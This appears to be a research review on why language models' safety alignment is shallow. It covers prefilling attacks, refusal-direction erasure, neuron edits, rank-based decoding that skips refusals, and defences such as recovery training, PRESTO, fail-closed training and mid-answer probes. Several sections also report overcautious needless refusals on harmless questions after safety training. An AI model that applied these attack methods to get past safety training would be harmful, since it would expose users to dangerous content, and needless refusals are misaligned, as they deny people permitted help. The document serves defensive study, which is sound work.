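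This describes the attacks correctly, since a prefill is an injection at step zero, but the causation could equally run the other way. If training changed only the first few predictions, every later step would be unprotected, and shallowness would explain the broader vulnerability. Showing that there is another cause requires a model that still gives in to harmful text even though training has clearly changed its later predictions. The DPO models of Kumar and colleagues come close, because prefilling still often worked on them after training had made the later tokens of harmful answers much less likely.

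Park and Kim also report that how closely a model's activations align with refusal directions does not predict how well the model withstands an injection. This need not conflict with the *J-Anchor* measurements, in which the refusal signal at the first prefill token was higher in attacks that later failed. Those measurements compared different requests within one model and came from tokens inside the prefill, whereas Park and Kim studied a model's robustness to injected text.

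A high refusal reading in a model's activations does not reliably indicate safety, even if raising it artificially can restore refusals. A model in the middle of a refusal will have activations typical of refusing, because that is what it is writing. Each injected token then produces new activations, and how far these move away from refusal depends on the model's weights. Two models could have equally strong refusal readings at token 50 and respond quite differently to an injected token at position 51.

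### Going back to a preference

The evidence that training affects more than the first words of an answer is less direct. Leading open-weight models usually withstand a generic friendly opening, which would be odd if training had changed only the first words. A study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, raises another possibility, that a model can detect that somebody else wrote part of its answer.

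In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) mostly avoided harmful requests, because a model that refuses to continue a harmful text may be reacting to the harm without recognising that it didn't write the text. (This is a different Wang from the two whose fine-tuning studies came up earlier.) The researchers instead wrote 1,527 questions about trivial preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only the questions that a model always answered the same way.

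They then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice, in one of three places:

- in the model's reasoning, or for closed models in a visible imitation of it
- in the first 25 words or so of its answer, which broke off in mid-sentence
- in a complete earlier turn of the conversation

Afterwards they measured detection by asking the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. They measured resistance by having another model judge whether the final answer had moved away from the inserted position.

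Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never wrongly disowned its own text. With the most helpful form of questioning, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning, so the lower figures understate what it can do. In 25% of cases with inserted reasoning and 28% with an invented earlier turn, it reverted to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign.

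Opus 4.5 reverted least when the insertion came at the start of the answer, the position that most resembles a prefilling attack. In 28% of cases it recognised the insertion when asked but had still followed it, and in only 12% it reverted without recognising it. It detected at most 35% of insertions of any type, so it can have both recognised and resisted at most another 7%. It therefore kept to its own preference in no more than about a fifth of cases, compared with 48.6% when the insertion was in the reasoning. So a model will usually continue in the direction of somebody else's opening, even when only a choice of video games is at stake. Autoregressive consistency predicts this, and it has nothing to do with safety training.

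If the models' preference came from post-training, the cases in which they reverted show that such a preference can persist after 25 contrary words. Wang and colleagues did not run the questions on base models, however, so some of the preference may come from pretraining. Models can also return to a preference more easily than to a refusal. Writers often praise one option and then choose the other, so an argument for blockbusters is only weak evidence that the writer will pick them. But writers rarely begin to give harmful instructions and then decline.

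Recognising an insertion and resisting it were also largely separate, with a correlation of only 0.08 across models, insertion types and directions. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often, but this had little consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended on whether the text went against the model's usual preference, which raised the odds of moving away from the inserted position by a factor of 6.5 to 32.4 across models. Models seem to return to their usual preference mostly because the text conflicts with it, not because they detect the insertion.

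The results for harmful material are harder to interpret. In conversations where the earlier turns described seriously misaligned actions, Opus 4.5 disowned those turns 88% of the time when asked. But the researchers had no comparable conversations that the model had really written, so they could not measure how often it wrongly disowned its own turns. In a test with harmless programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Some models also used accidental clues, such as formatting tags left in by the test software. When the researchers only asked models to continue an altered conversation, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones that ever remarked on the change.

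This complicates the use of prefills to measure the depth of alignment. Suppose a model refuses after a harmful opening partly because the opening doesn't sound like its own writing. A prefilling test would then overstate how well the model recovers when random sampling leads it to write such an opening itself. The experiments on preferences make this less likely, because they found only a weak link between recognizing a prefill and resisting it, but they don't settle the question for harmful requests.

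### Few tokens or few components

Alignment can also be "shallow" in the sense that a model's refusals may depend on a small number of parts of the network, wherever in the answer those parts act. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, cite three findings of this sort. Huang and colleagues traced safety in Llama models to about 50 attention heads. Chen and colleagues found that 5% of neurons accounted for more than 90% of the causal effect on safety. Kazemi and colleagues got past a model's refusals by changing a single neuron.

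Different attacks exploit these two weaknesses. A prefill changes the text but not the network, whereas someone who disables a neuron or erases the refusal direction needs no prefill, because the model no longer refuses. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats insufficient depth and fragile internal mechanisms as separate problems of current safety training. A network could spread refusal over thousands of components and still be shallowly aligned, if those components only helped choose the first word of the answer.

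The two weaknesses may still have a common origin. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, a study from August 2026, examines this in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that the training loss on the first tokens of refusals changes the model's activations along directions that partly coincide with those that carry refusal. If most refusals in the training data start alike, the changes will tend to point the same way, and erasing one direction then removes much of the refusal. A common measure of this concentration is the stable rank,

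$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the size of the changes along their $i$-th main direction and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. It is 1 if everything lies along one direction. If the changes are spread equally over ten directions, it is 10, and erasing one of them leaves nine tenths of the squared total. The study finds that more varied refusal openings can raise the stable rank and weaken attacks that erase a direction. But varied openings are still openings, so this training could leave the model just as exposed to a prefill.

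Whether refusal appears concentrated in a single direction also depends on the method used to study it. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) compares the activations of Llama 3 8B before and after safety training and finds that several directions jointly control safety behaviour. Erasing one direction may be enough to stop many refusals even if others contribute to them.

### Three ways to teach refusal

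Most work on components examines finished chat models, so it can't show whether the training method affects the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues trained the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B themselves, using plain SFT, SFT on answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO. Like DPO, ORPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it doesn't need a frozen copy of the model.

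This table gives two percentages for each version. Attack success is the share of 420 harmful StrongREJECT prompts, some of them disguised, that drew a harmful answer. Needless refusals are the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Measure | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
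| Llama-3.1-8B | Needless refusals | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Attack success | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Needless refusals | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Attack success | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Needless refusals | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

The methods also produced different internal structures. In all three models, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless requests was largest in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

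The researchers copied the activations of individual components between runs on harmful and harmless prompts and measured the effect on refusal. In the SFT version of Llama, the strongest component was an attention head in layer 30 that worked against refusal (−0.33). After training with reasoning, it was the feed-forward block of layer 31, which strongly favoured refusal (+0.90), and after ORPO the effect was spread over several feed-forward blocks. Qwen relied mainly on feed-forward blocks whatever the training method, so which components matter also depends on the original model.

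Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method changes how refusal works inside the network, regardless of the data. The evidence for this is strongest for the two forms of SFT, which used the same 20,000 prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used a different version of the data, with 11,179 prompts. This difference may partly explain ORPO's lower success rates and distinctive structure. Run-to-run noise is another concern, since 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma model.

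The Gemma results also show that spreading refusal over many components isn't enough to make it robust. After both SFT and ORPO, the tested components all contributed to refusal to a similar degree. Yet on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time after SFT and 3.4% after ORPO, so something other than the spread must account for the difference.

The researchers also describe a trilemma. None of the three methods met all three goals: spreading refusals over many components, avoiding both needless refusals and a loss of general ability, and keeping refusals correctable through small edits. This conflict is partly built into the definitions, because a behaviour that depends on many components will be hard to change by editing one. For example, steering Gemma through a single attention head had little useful effect. All the attacks went through the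 user's request, so the study doesn't show whether any of the methods makes a model better at recovering from a harmful opening.

### A pull towards pretraining

The elasticity explanation attributes the weakness to the whole model's training history. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) argues that an aligned model tends to keep what it learned in pretraining and lose what it learned in alignment as soon as further training disturbs it.

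Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. According to the theory, when further training disturbs the model, its compression of each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, compression of the safety data should change roughly 10,000 times as much. In their experiments, the effect grew stronger with larger models and more pretraining data. Ji and colleagues say the theory's main weakness is an assumption about how the data are distributed, and they have not tested the theory through the whole of pretraining and alignment.

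*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises two predictions of the theory. The first, resistance, is that a model is harder to align than to return to its earlier state. Ji and colleagues found lower training loss when returning models to their earlier state than when aligning them. The second, rebound, is that more deeply aligned models revert faster. "Deeply" here refers to distance from the pretrained state, not position in the answer.

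Some earlier results don't fit rebound very well. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmless examples, the version that had received more refusal training kept more of its refusals. However, this compares the models only after fine-tuning, while rebound concerns how fast a model returns to its pretrained state. Llama also lost some general knowledge during full fine-tuning, which a model simply returning to that state should have kept.

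*Continual Safety Alignment* finds that individual training examples differ in how strongly they cause a model to revert, so data size can't be the only influence either.

If pretraining does pull the model back, changing the pretraining data should change the behavior it returns to. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They divided the pretraining text into segments of up to about 100 words and inserted a short verdict after each, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. They ended the text after an unsafe verdict. The resulting model was less vulnerable to prefilling, adversarial suffixes, and harmless and harmful fine-tuning than a conventionally trained model of the same size.

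Elasticity would explain the improvement after fine-tuning. But the model had also practised judging a text and stopping at regular intervals, which trained it at every depth, so the shallow account explains the result equally well. The later SFT data also contained the verdicts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues shows why removing harmful text from pretraining may not be enough. Using invented drugs and effects, they deleted every statement that named a drug as a way to cause a harm, but kept ordinary statements about side effects. The model could still work out the forbidden answers. Prefilling obtained them 30.6% of the time, compared with 7.6% for a model trained on the same data with verdicts. After harmless fine-tuning, the rates were 43.2% and 2.2%, respectively. The state a model returns to can therefore be unsafe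 even if its training data contained no harmful answers.

### Predictions that differ

Most of these accounts could be true together because they concern different things, but they can still be tested against each other where their predictions differ. Bach and colleagues call the problem incomplete learning at later positions. Their account seeks to explain why training is shallow, so it makes largely the same predictions about attacks as shallow alignment.

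| Account | Source of the weakness | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow training | Predictions after the first few tokens stay close to the base model's | After a harmful opening, an aligned model turns back hardly more often than its base model |
| Autoregressive consistency | Text of one kind makes more of the same kind likely, at any position | Harmful text often succeeds even where training has greatly changed the later predictions |
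| Few components | Refusal depends on a small part of the network | Disabling that part removes refusals even if nobody supplies any of the answer |
| Elasticity | Further training moves the model back towards pretraining | After the same fine-tuning, models with more pretraining lose more of their refusals |
| Recognition of inserted text | Models treat foreign text differently from their own | A model recovers more often from somebody else's harmful opening than from an equally harmful one of its own |

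Shallow training and autoregressive consistency are the hardest explanations to tell apart. Both predict that a prefill or an insertion will work on a model with ordinary safety training. Kwon's base models depended on the prefill much as the aligned one did, which supports autoregressive consistency as a mechanism but is compatible with both explanations. The DPO results of Kumar and colleagues distinguish the two better. Harmful openings succeeded far less often after training than before, which goes against the strictest version of shallow training, but they still succeeded often, as autoregressive consistency would predict.

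A sharper test could use the copy of Llama-2 that learned to recover from harmful openings. Its answer could begin with either 100 tokens of harmful text or 75 tokens of refusal followed by 25 harmful ones. In both cases the model would have to start recovering at the 101st token, so if only depth matters, the two attacks should succeed about equally often. If the amount of harmful text matters, the fully harmful opening should succeed more often. If the model learned to recover only in situations like those in its training, the interrupted refusal could succeed more often, despite containing a quarter as much harmful text.

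## Training models to turn back in the middle of an answer

If models rarely abandon a harmful answer because ordinary safety training includes too few examples of doing so, adding more should help. Qi and colleagues trained models on safety recovery examples, in which an answer begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal, often in mid-sentence.

### Safety recovery examples

Each example combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Qi and colleagues collected 256 requests, most of them from an existing set of attempts to provoke harmful answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a copy of it that had lost its safety through fine-tuning wrote the harmful answers. The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further to minimise

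$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where $h_{\le k}$ stands for the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. In half the cases $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. In the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. The first term counts only the tokens of the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful beginning, only what to write after it.

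The second term preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. Here $x'$ is a harmless instruction from the public Alpaca dataset, and $y'$ is the original Llama-2-7B-Chat's answer to it. The model would already answer in much the same way, so training on this term changes it little. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the harmless examples had four fifths of the weight. Training took about 160 gradient steps.

| Attack | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
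|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Adversarial suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Repeated sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The prefills in the test came from a different model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and answered requests that were not in the training data, so Llama must have learned more than to recognise particular passages. But every prefill was the beginning of a complete harmful answer, as in training. Recovery-trained models also become less well protected when the harmful text runs to 500 tokens.

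Retraining weakened suffix attacks less than prefilling attacks, especially on HEx-PHI, where the suffix attacks' success rate only halved. One reason may be that the researchers searched for new suffixes against the retrained model, which is a harder test than reusing the same attack, as they did with the prefills.

The model lost little of its general ability. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by at most 1.3 points, and two rose.

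### How far the practice carries

Extra safety training could improve results for reasons unrelated to depth. To test whether depth mattered, Qi and colleagues repeated the training with different limits on the length of the harmful openings. The table gives the success rate of prefilling attacks in percent.

| Longest opening in training | 5 tokens prefilled | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
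| No recovery training | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 47.9 |
| 5 tokens | 3.0 | 8.8 | 30.6 | 41.8 | 39.1 | 40.0 |
| 25 tokens | 0.9 | 2.1 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| 50 tokens | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| 100 tokens | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

The four models were retrained on the same requests and refusals, with the same share of harmful openings. Only the length of the openings differed, yet a 40-token prefill succeeded 41.8% of the time on one model and 4.5% on another. Extra safety training by itself can therefore explain only a small part of the improvement. Lyu and colleagues found a similar result when they compared refusals placed straight after the request with refusals placed after a harmful opening.

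A 160-token prefill worked 22.7% of the time on the model trained on openings of up to 25 tokens. If the model had learned to recover only at the positions covered in training, the rate should have been about 48%, as it was for the original model. If it had learned to stop whenever an answer turns out to be harmful, the rate should have stayed near 2%. The result falls between the two, so the model seems to have learned some of each.

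Starting more of the safety examples with harmful text also made the model more resistant. Prefills of 160 tokens succeeded 14.8% of the time when a quarter of the examples began this way, and 5.2% when all of them did. The extra training for that last model included no plain refusals, but it still refused every direct request, presumably because it had already learned to do so. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 48.7%, about three points below the original model's.

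### A penalty for failing to turn back

Young, whose zero-gradient theorem says that ordinary training gets no signal from tokens after the harm is settled, proposes to supply one with a recovery penalty. It adds this term to the usual objective:

$$\mu\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\Big(1 - P_\theta(y_t \in R \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big)\right]$$

$R$ is a set of tokens that indicate a return to safety, such as "Sorry", and $Q$ is a set of harmful beginnings. At each position in a harmful beginning, training penalizes the model for any probability it gives to tokens outside $R$. $\mu$ sets the size of this penalty, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can reduce it at later positions.

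$Q$ supplies the missing signal because it contains the same number of harmful beginnings however well the model behaves. In ordinary RLHF, the model's own answers contain fewer of them as its behavior improves.

In the earlier example with two choices, the model turned back after "Sure" 10% of the time. Once it said "Sure" in only 1% of its answers, the gradient for turning back was 0.0009. If $Q$ supplies the "Sure" every time and $\mu$ is 1, the penalty's gradient is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, a hundred times as large.

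Young also works out where such training would end. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the base model turns to a recovery token after a given harmful beginning, and let $\beta = \mu\gamma^{t-1}$ be the price at that position. At the minimum of the objective, the new probability is

$$p = \sigma\big(\operatorname{logit}(p_0) + \beta\big), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p_0) = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The penalty multiplies the odds of turning back by $e^{\beta}$. If $p_0$ is 0.01, the odds start at 1 to 99. With $\beta = 5$, they grow by a factor of about 148, to roughly 1.5 to 1, and the probability of turning back is about 0.60. The divergence from the base model at that position is then about 2.1, slightly more than Bach and colleagues measured at the first tokens of an ordinary aligned Llama.

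A harmful opening such as "Sure" multiplies the odds of compliance, the penalty multiplies the odds of recovery, and the outcome depends on which factor is larger. If a long opening has reduced $p_0$ to one in a million, $\beta$ has to be 13.8 to make recovery as likely as not. Discounting also greatly weakens the penalty at later positions. With $\mu = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta$ has dropped to 1.85 by the hundredth token, which raises a 1% chance of recovery to only 6%. The model's safety alignment would still be shallow, though less so than before.

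The figure of 0.60 is only an illustration, because the formula rests on two simplifications:

- It holds exactly only once the harm is settled. Before that, the usual harm term acts as well, mostly in the same direction.
- It charges for divergence from the base model on the same harmful beginnings that $Q$ supplies. If the charge applies only to the model's own answers, where such beginnings are rare, changing the model's response to them costs very little and the effective $\beta$ is much larger.

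Young offers the penalty as a theoretical basis for safety recovery examples, but a model would learn from the two at very different speeds. If $p$ is the probability of recovery, the gradient of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of recovery has size $p(1-p)$. When $p$ is one in a million, that is about one millionth, so training would hardly get started. A recovery example uses the loss $-\log p$, whose gradient has size $1-p$. This is largest when recovery is least likely, and is nearly 1 in this case.

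The recovery examples also train a complete refusal, while the penalty rewards single tokens. Young's list of possible recovery tokens includes "I", but a model could write "I" and still continue with the harmful answer.

### Refusal first, harmful text close behind

At the minimum of Young's objective, the recovery tokens gain probability and the probabilities of all other tokens shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same. If a harmful word was the most likely continuation before training, it is still more likely than anything except the recovery tokens. In the example with $\beta = 5$, a harmful word that started with a probability of 0.5 would still have a probability of 0.2.

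In *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, Vega and Singh (2026) argue that safety recovery training can make a refusal the most likely continuation while leaving harmful continuations among the highly ranked alternatives. Software normally draws tokens according to their probability, so an ordinary user would seldom see the harmful continuations. But anyone who runs an open-weight model controls how the software picks tokens, and Vega and Singh show that they can still extract harmful content from recovery-trained models by skipping the refusals.

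This fits how the training loss works. Training on a refusal raises the probability of its next token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. Once the refusal token has a probability of 99%, training barely lowers the score of a harmful token at 0.5%, even if that token ranks second.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether the attacker can choose the model's tokens, and a company that hosts a model can keep control over that choice. Part of any success is also the attacker's own work, since a person who picked every token by hand could write the harmful text without the model. The result is more interesting as evidence about recovery training, which apparently puts a refusal ahead of the harmful continuation without doing much to remove it.

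Vega and Singh therefore want models to match the ranking of tokens in the training examples, not only the probability of the refusal. In a recovery example, a refusal follows the harmful opening, so the word that would continue the harmful answer should rank no higher than many unrelated words. A model that reproduced this ranking would put the harmful word far down its list of possible next words.

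Their method, PRESTO, does this by regulating how much attention the model pays to the harmful prefill during training. This probably helps because a harmful sentence makes a particular next word likely only if the model takes the sentence into account. Kwon's experiments also suggest this, since cutting attention to the prefill made harmful continuations much rarer. Kwon cut attention while the model was running, whereas PRESTO builds the change into the weights.

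On three open models, PRESTO lowered the mean StrongREJECT score, which measures how harmful the answers are, by a factor of up to 4.7 under the rank-based attack. The remaining harm can't be worked out from this ratio alone, because a fall from 0.47 to 0.10 and a fall from 0.047 to 0.010 would both be 4.7-fold improvements.

### Searching for the worst interruption

Lyu and colleagues moved the harmful text from the start of the answer to the middle of a refusal. For each request, their training tries a 50-token harmful passage at 32 random positions and picks the one at which the current model is most inclined to carry on. With $\tau$ for everything up to the end of the passage, they measure this inclination as

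$$\Phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\log P_\theta(h_{\text{next}} \mid \tau) \;-\; \max_{c}\,\frac{1}{|c|}\log P_\theta(c \mid \tau)$$

where $h_{\text{next}}$ is the next $n$ tokens of the harmful answer and $c$ runs over four standard openings of a refusal. Dividing by the length gives an average per token. If the tokens of the harmful continuation typically have a probability of 0.5 and those of the best refusal 0.05, $\Phi$ is $\log 10$, or 2.3. The model then learns to write the full refusal from the position with the highest value. The idea comes from adversarial training, in which a network trains on the altered inputs that it currently handles worst.

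This training protected Llama-2-7B-Chat against both interrupted refusals and ordinary prefills. Most test passages differed in length from the training passages, and the ordinary prefills also differed in position.

The training also helped against attacks that change only the request. On 200 HarmBench requests, adversarial suffixes succeeded 2.5% of the time, down from 34.5%. The success rates of three other attacks fell from 0.5–7.5% to 1% or less. But Lyu and colleagues compared these results only with the original model's, so training on harmful openings might have worked as well.

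They also did not train a model with harmful text at random positions instead of the worst ones found by the search. It is therefore unclear whether the search adds anything beyond varying the position of the text.

### Refusal that survives damage

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, address a different weakness, the dependence of refusal on a single direction in the model's activations. A system fails closed if a fault leaves it in its safe state, like a gas valve that shuts when the power goes out. Coalson and Hong want a model to still refuse when an attack disables one of the mechanisms behind refusal.

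Their training runs in rounds. Each round looks for a direction on which refusal currently depends, erases it together with all the directions from earlier rounds, and trains the model to refuse anyway. If the columns of $U_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the first $k$ directions, the erasure is

$$h' = h - U_k U_k^{\top} h$$

which extends the formula for a single refusal direction to several at once. The model trains on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and on 4,700 harmless ones, for which its predictions have to stay close to the original model's.

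After ten rounds, erasing all ten directions from Llama-3-8B at once raised its rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy, erasing only the newest direction in each round. Erasing all ten directions from that copy raised its rate to 97%.

None of the training answers began harmfully, so a prefilling test can show whether redundancy inside the network also makes a model better at turning back. Coalson and Hong started the models' answers with the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable opening. The attack's average success rate over five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the results varied widely by model. The rate was at most 5.5% on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, and between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama-3-8B.

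On Llama-3-8B, however, six kinds of attack made through the request succeeded only 0.5% of the time on average, the lowest rate among the models. So a model can have several independent ways to refuse and still continue nearly any harmful opening. This is strong evidence that depending on a few tokens and depending on a few components are separate weaknesses, but it doesn't explain why the other models improved so much.

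Recovery training, by contrast, seems to help with both. When the researchers erased the refusal direction in the original Llama-3-8B, it gave harmful answers to 92.5% of requests, averaged over two ways of finding the direction. After recovery training, the figure was 9.0%, about the same as after fail-closed training (8.5%).

The benefit was much smaller on Gemma-2-9B, where one attack that disguises the request succeeded 82% of the time both before and after recovery training. The attack reduced the model's activation along the refusal direction by 96%. When Coalson and Hong restored that activation while the model was writing, the attack never succeeded, but a random change of the same size left its success rate at 80%. Refusal in this model evidently still depended on that one direction.

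Xie and colleagues' DeepRefusal method combines the two approaches. During training, it erases the refusal direction at random layers and tokens and also uses harmful prefills, so the model has to rebuild its refusal from a compromised state. In Coalson and Hong's tests, attacks through the request succeeded 3.3% of the time on average after DeepRefusal, 1.6% after fail-closed training and 11.1% after recovery training. Without Gemma-2-9B, the average for recovery training would be 4.0%. Coalson and Hong didn't report prefilling results for the rival methods, so it isn't clear which protects best against prefilling, the attack that recovery examples were made for.

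### A role, an early decision and practice from the start

Other methods include no harmful openings in the training data. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to take on a character. They had Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, invent a person who is honest, kind and principled. They assembled 609 questions from two personality tests and an international survey of values, together with a few harmful requests for the character to refuse. A language model answered in character, and the researchers expanded the answers into various scenes.

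They chose personality questions because an answer reveals who is speaking only if other people would have answered differently. Bayes' rule expresses this as

$$P(\text{role} \mid \text{question, answer}) = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, role})\;P(\text{role})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}$$

An honest person and a dishonest person will both name Paris as the capital of France, so that answer doesn't change the probability of either role. They are less likely to give the same answer about whether to return a lost wallet.

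Pang and colleagues report that their models resisted prefilling substantially more than after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and refused fewer harmless requests. They trained four base models and two instruction-tuned ones, and saw gains on most of the base models and in some of the other settings. Since the training consists of values and plain refusals, the resistance to prefills must have carried over from something else the model learned. Perhaps a friendly opening is weaker evidence of compliance when it comes from a character who would never comply. But they compared their method with ordinary refusal training, so the results don't show that a role works better than practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

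The models in *ShallowDefend* assess a request before they decide whether to answer it. This improves the early decision instead of adding later ones, and it can help with requests whose harm is easy to miss. But it doesn't teach a model to reverse a decision, so a prefill that takes the place of the assessment could still lead the model to comply.

Li and colleagues started much earlier, inserting safety verdicts throughout the pretraining text, and this also made prefilling less successful. Their method has an advantage over recovery examples because it doesn't depend on a particular kind of opening. But a developer has to decide on it before pretraining, whereas Qi and colleagues needed only 160 training steps on a finished model.

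### The price in needless refusals

A model can also become safer by refusing more requests of all kinds. Coalson and Hong checked for this with 50 XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. The table gives the percentage that each model answered.

| Model | Original | Recovery examples | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72 | 30 | 60 | 46 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 26 | 70 | 92 |
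| Gemma-2-2B | 98 | 40 | 34 | 88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 62 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94 | 98 | 72 | 96 |

Recovery training made three of the five models refuse most of the questions that sounded alarming but were harmless. The same models still answered about 97% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. The tests by Qi and colleagues could easily miss this change, because they measured general ability and not how models handle these questions.

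The training data may explain this. The harmless examples are everyday instructions, so the model has no examples from which to learn that a question can contain an alarming word and still deserve an answer. Fail-closed training, by contrast, included 200 XSTest questions, which gave it an advantage on this measure even though the test used different ones.

Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B kept answering after recovery training, but Gemma gained little protection. Attacks through the request still succeeded 39.6% of the time, compared with 47.5% before. Qwen became safer, but its quality score for longer conversations fell from 7.0 to 4.8 out of 10. Llama-3-8B's fell from 6.4 to 3.8. Coalson and Hong used the recommended settings for each method, and Qi and colleagues developed their method on Llama-2, so adjusting the settings might improve results on other models.

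The recovery-trained Llama-3-8B also refused 74% of harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous, so some of its resistance to attacks probably comes from a general readiness to refuse rather than from deeper alignment. A better test would prefill the start of a harmless answer that contains alarming words, such as the first half of a safety leaflet about poisons. A model that has learned to recognise harm in its own answer, rather than to break off at certain words, should finish the leaflet.

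## Restoring refusal while the model is writing

Recovery training changes a model's weights so that the model returns to refusing on its own. A company that hosts a model can also intervene while the model writes, without changing its weights. The best-tested method makes the model restart its answer at regular intervals to check whether it would now refuse.

### Starting the answer again

The markers that open a chat model's turn form the assistant header, which in Llama 3.1 includes the word "assistant". Models learn to refuse directly after this header, so Jiawei Zhang and colleagues tried inserting it again in the middle of an answer. Their paper, *Any-Depth Alignment*, describes two methods. One relies on a trial continuation:

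1. The model writes normally for a set number of tokens, for example 100.
2. The software copies the conversation so far and adds the assistant header to the end of the copy.
3. The model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens.
4. If these tokens contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and ends the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the model carries on with the original.

In the other method, the model only reads the added header and doesn't generate trial text. A linear probe classifies the model's activation at one of the header tokens, often the word "assistant". If the probe detects harm, the software stops the answer.

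The researchers trained the probe on about 22,000 harmless and 11,000 harmful answers, each cut to 500 tokens, taking a reading every 25 tokens. The probe was more than 99.5% accurate on answers not used in training. Probes that read the last token of the answer did worse in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless cases were hard to tell apart directly after the request, but they became easier to distinguish from the reading at the header as the answer grew.

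### Prefills of up to 2,500 tokens

To get very long harmful answers for the tests, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model until it complied with every request in four standard sets. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and the researchers used the beginnings as prefills. Nine open models almost never refused after a long prefill. With the probe, the software stopped nearly 100% of the answers at every length up to 2,500 tokens, five times the length of the answers in the probe's training data.

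The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens of harmful text, as a range over the four sets. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest questions that each check wrongly flagged. Llama Guard and Granite Guardian are separate classifiers from Meta and IBM.

| Defence | Refused or stopped (%) | Harmless questions flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3 | – |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3 | – |
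| Header with trial continuation | 79.2–93.6 | 6.2 |
| Header with probe | 99.7–100 | 0.4 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2 | 20.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0–94.9 | 1.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 95.6–99.6 | 8.6 |

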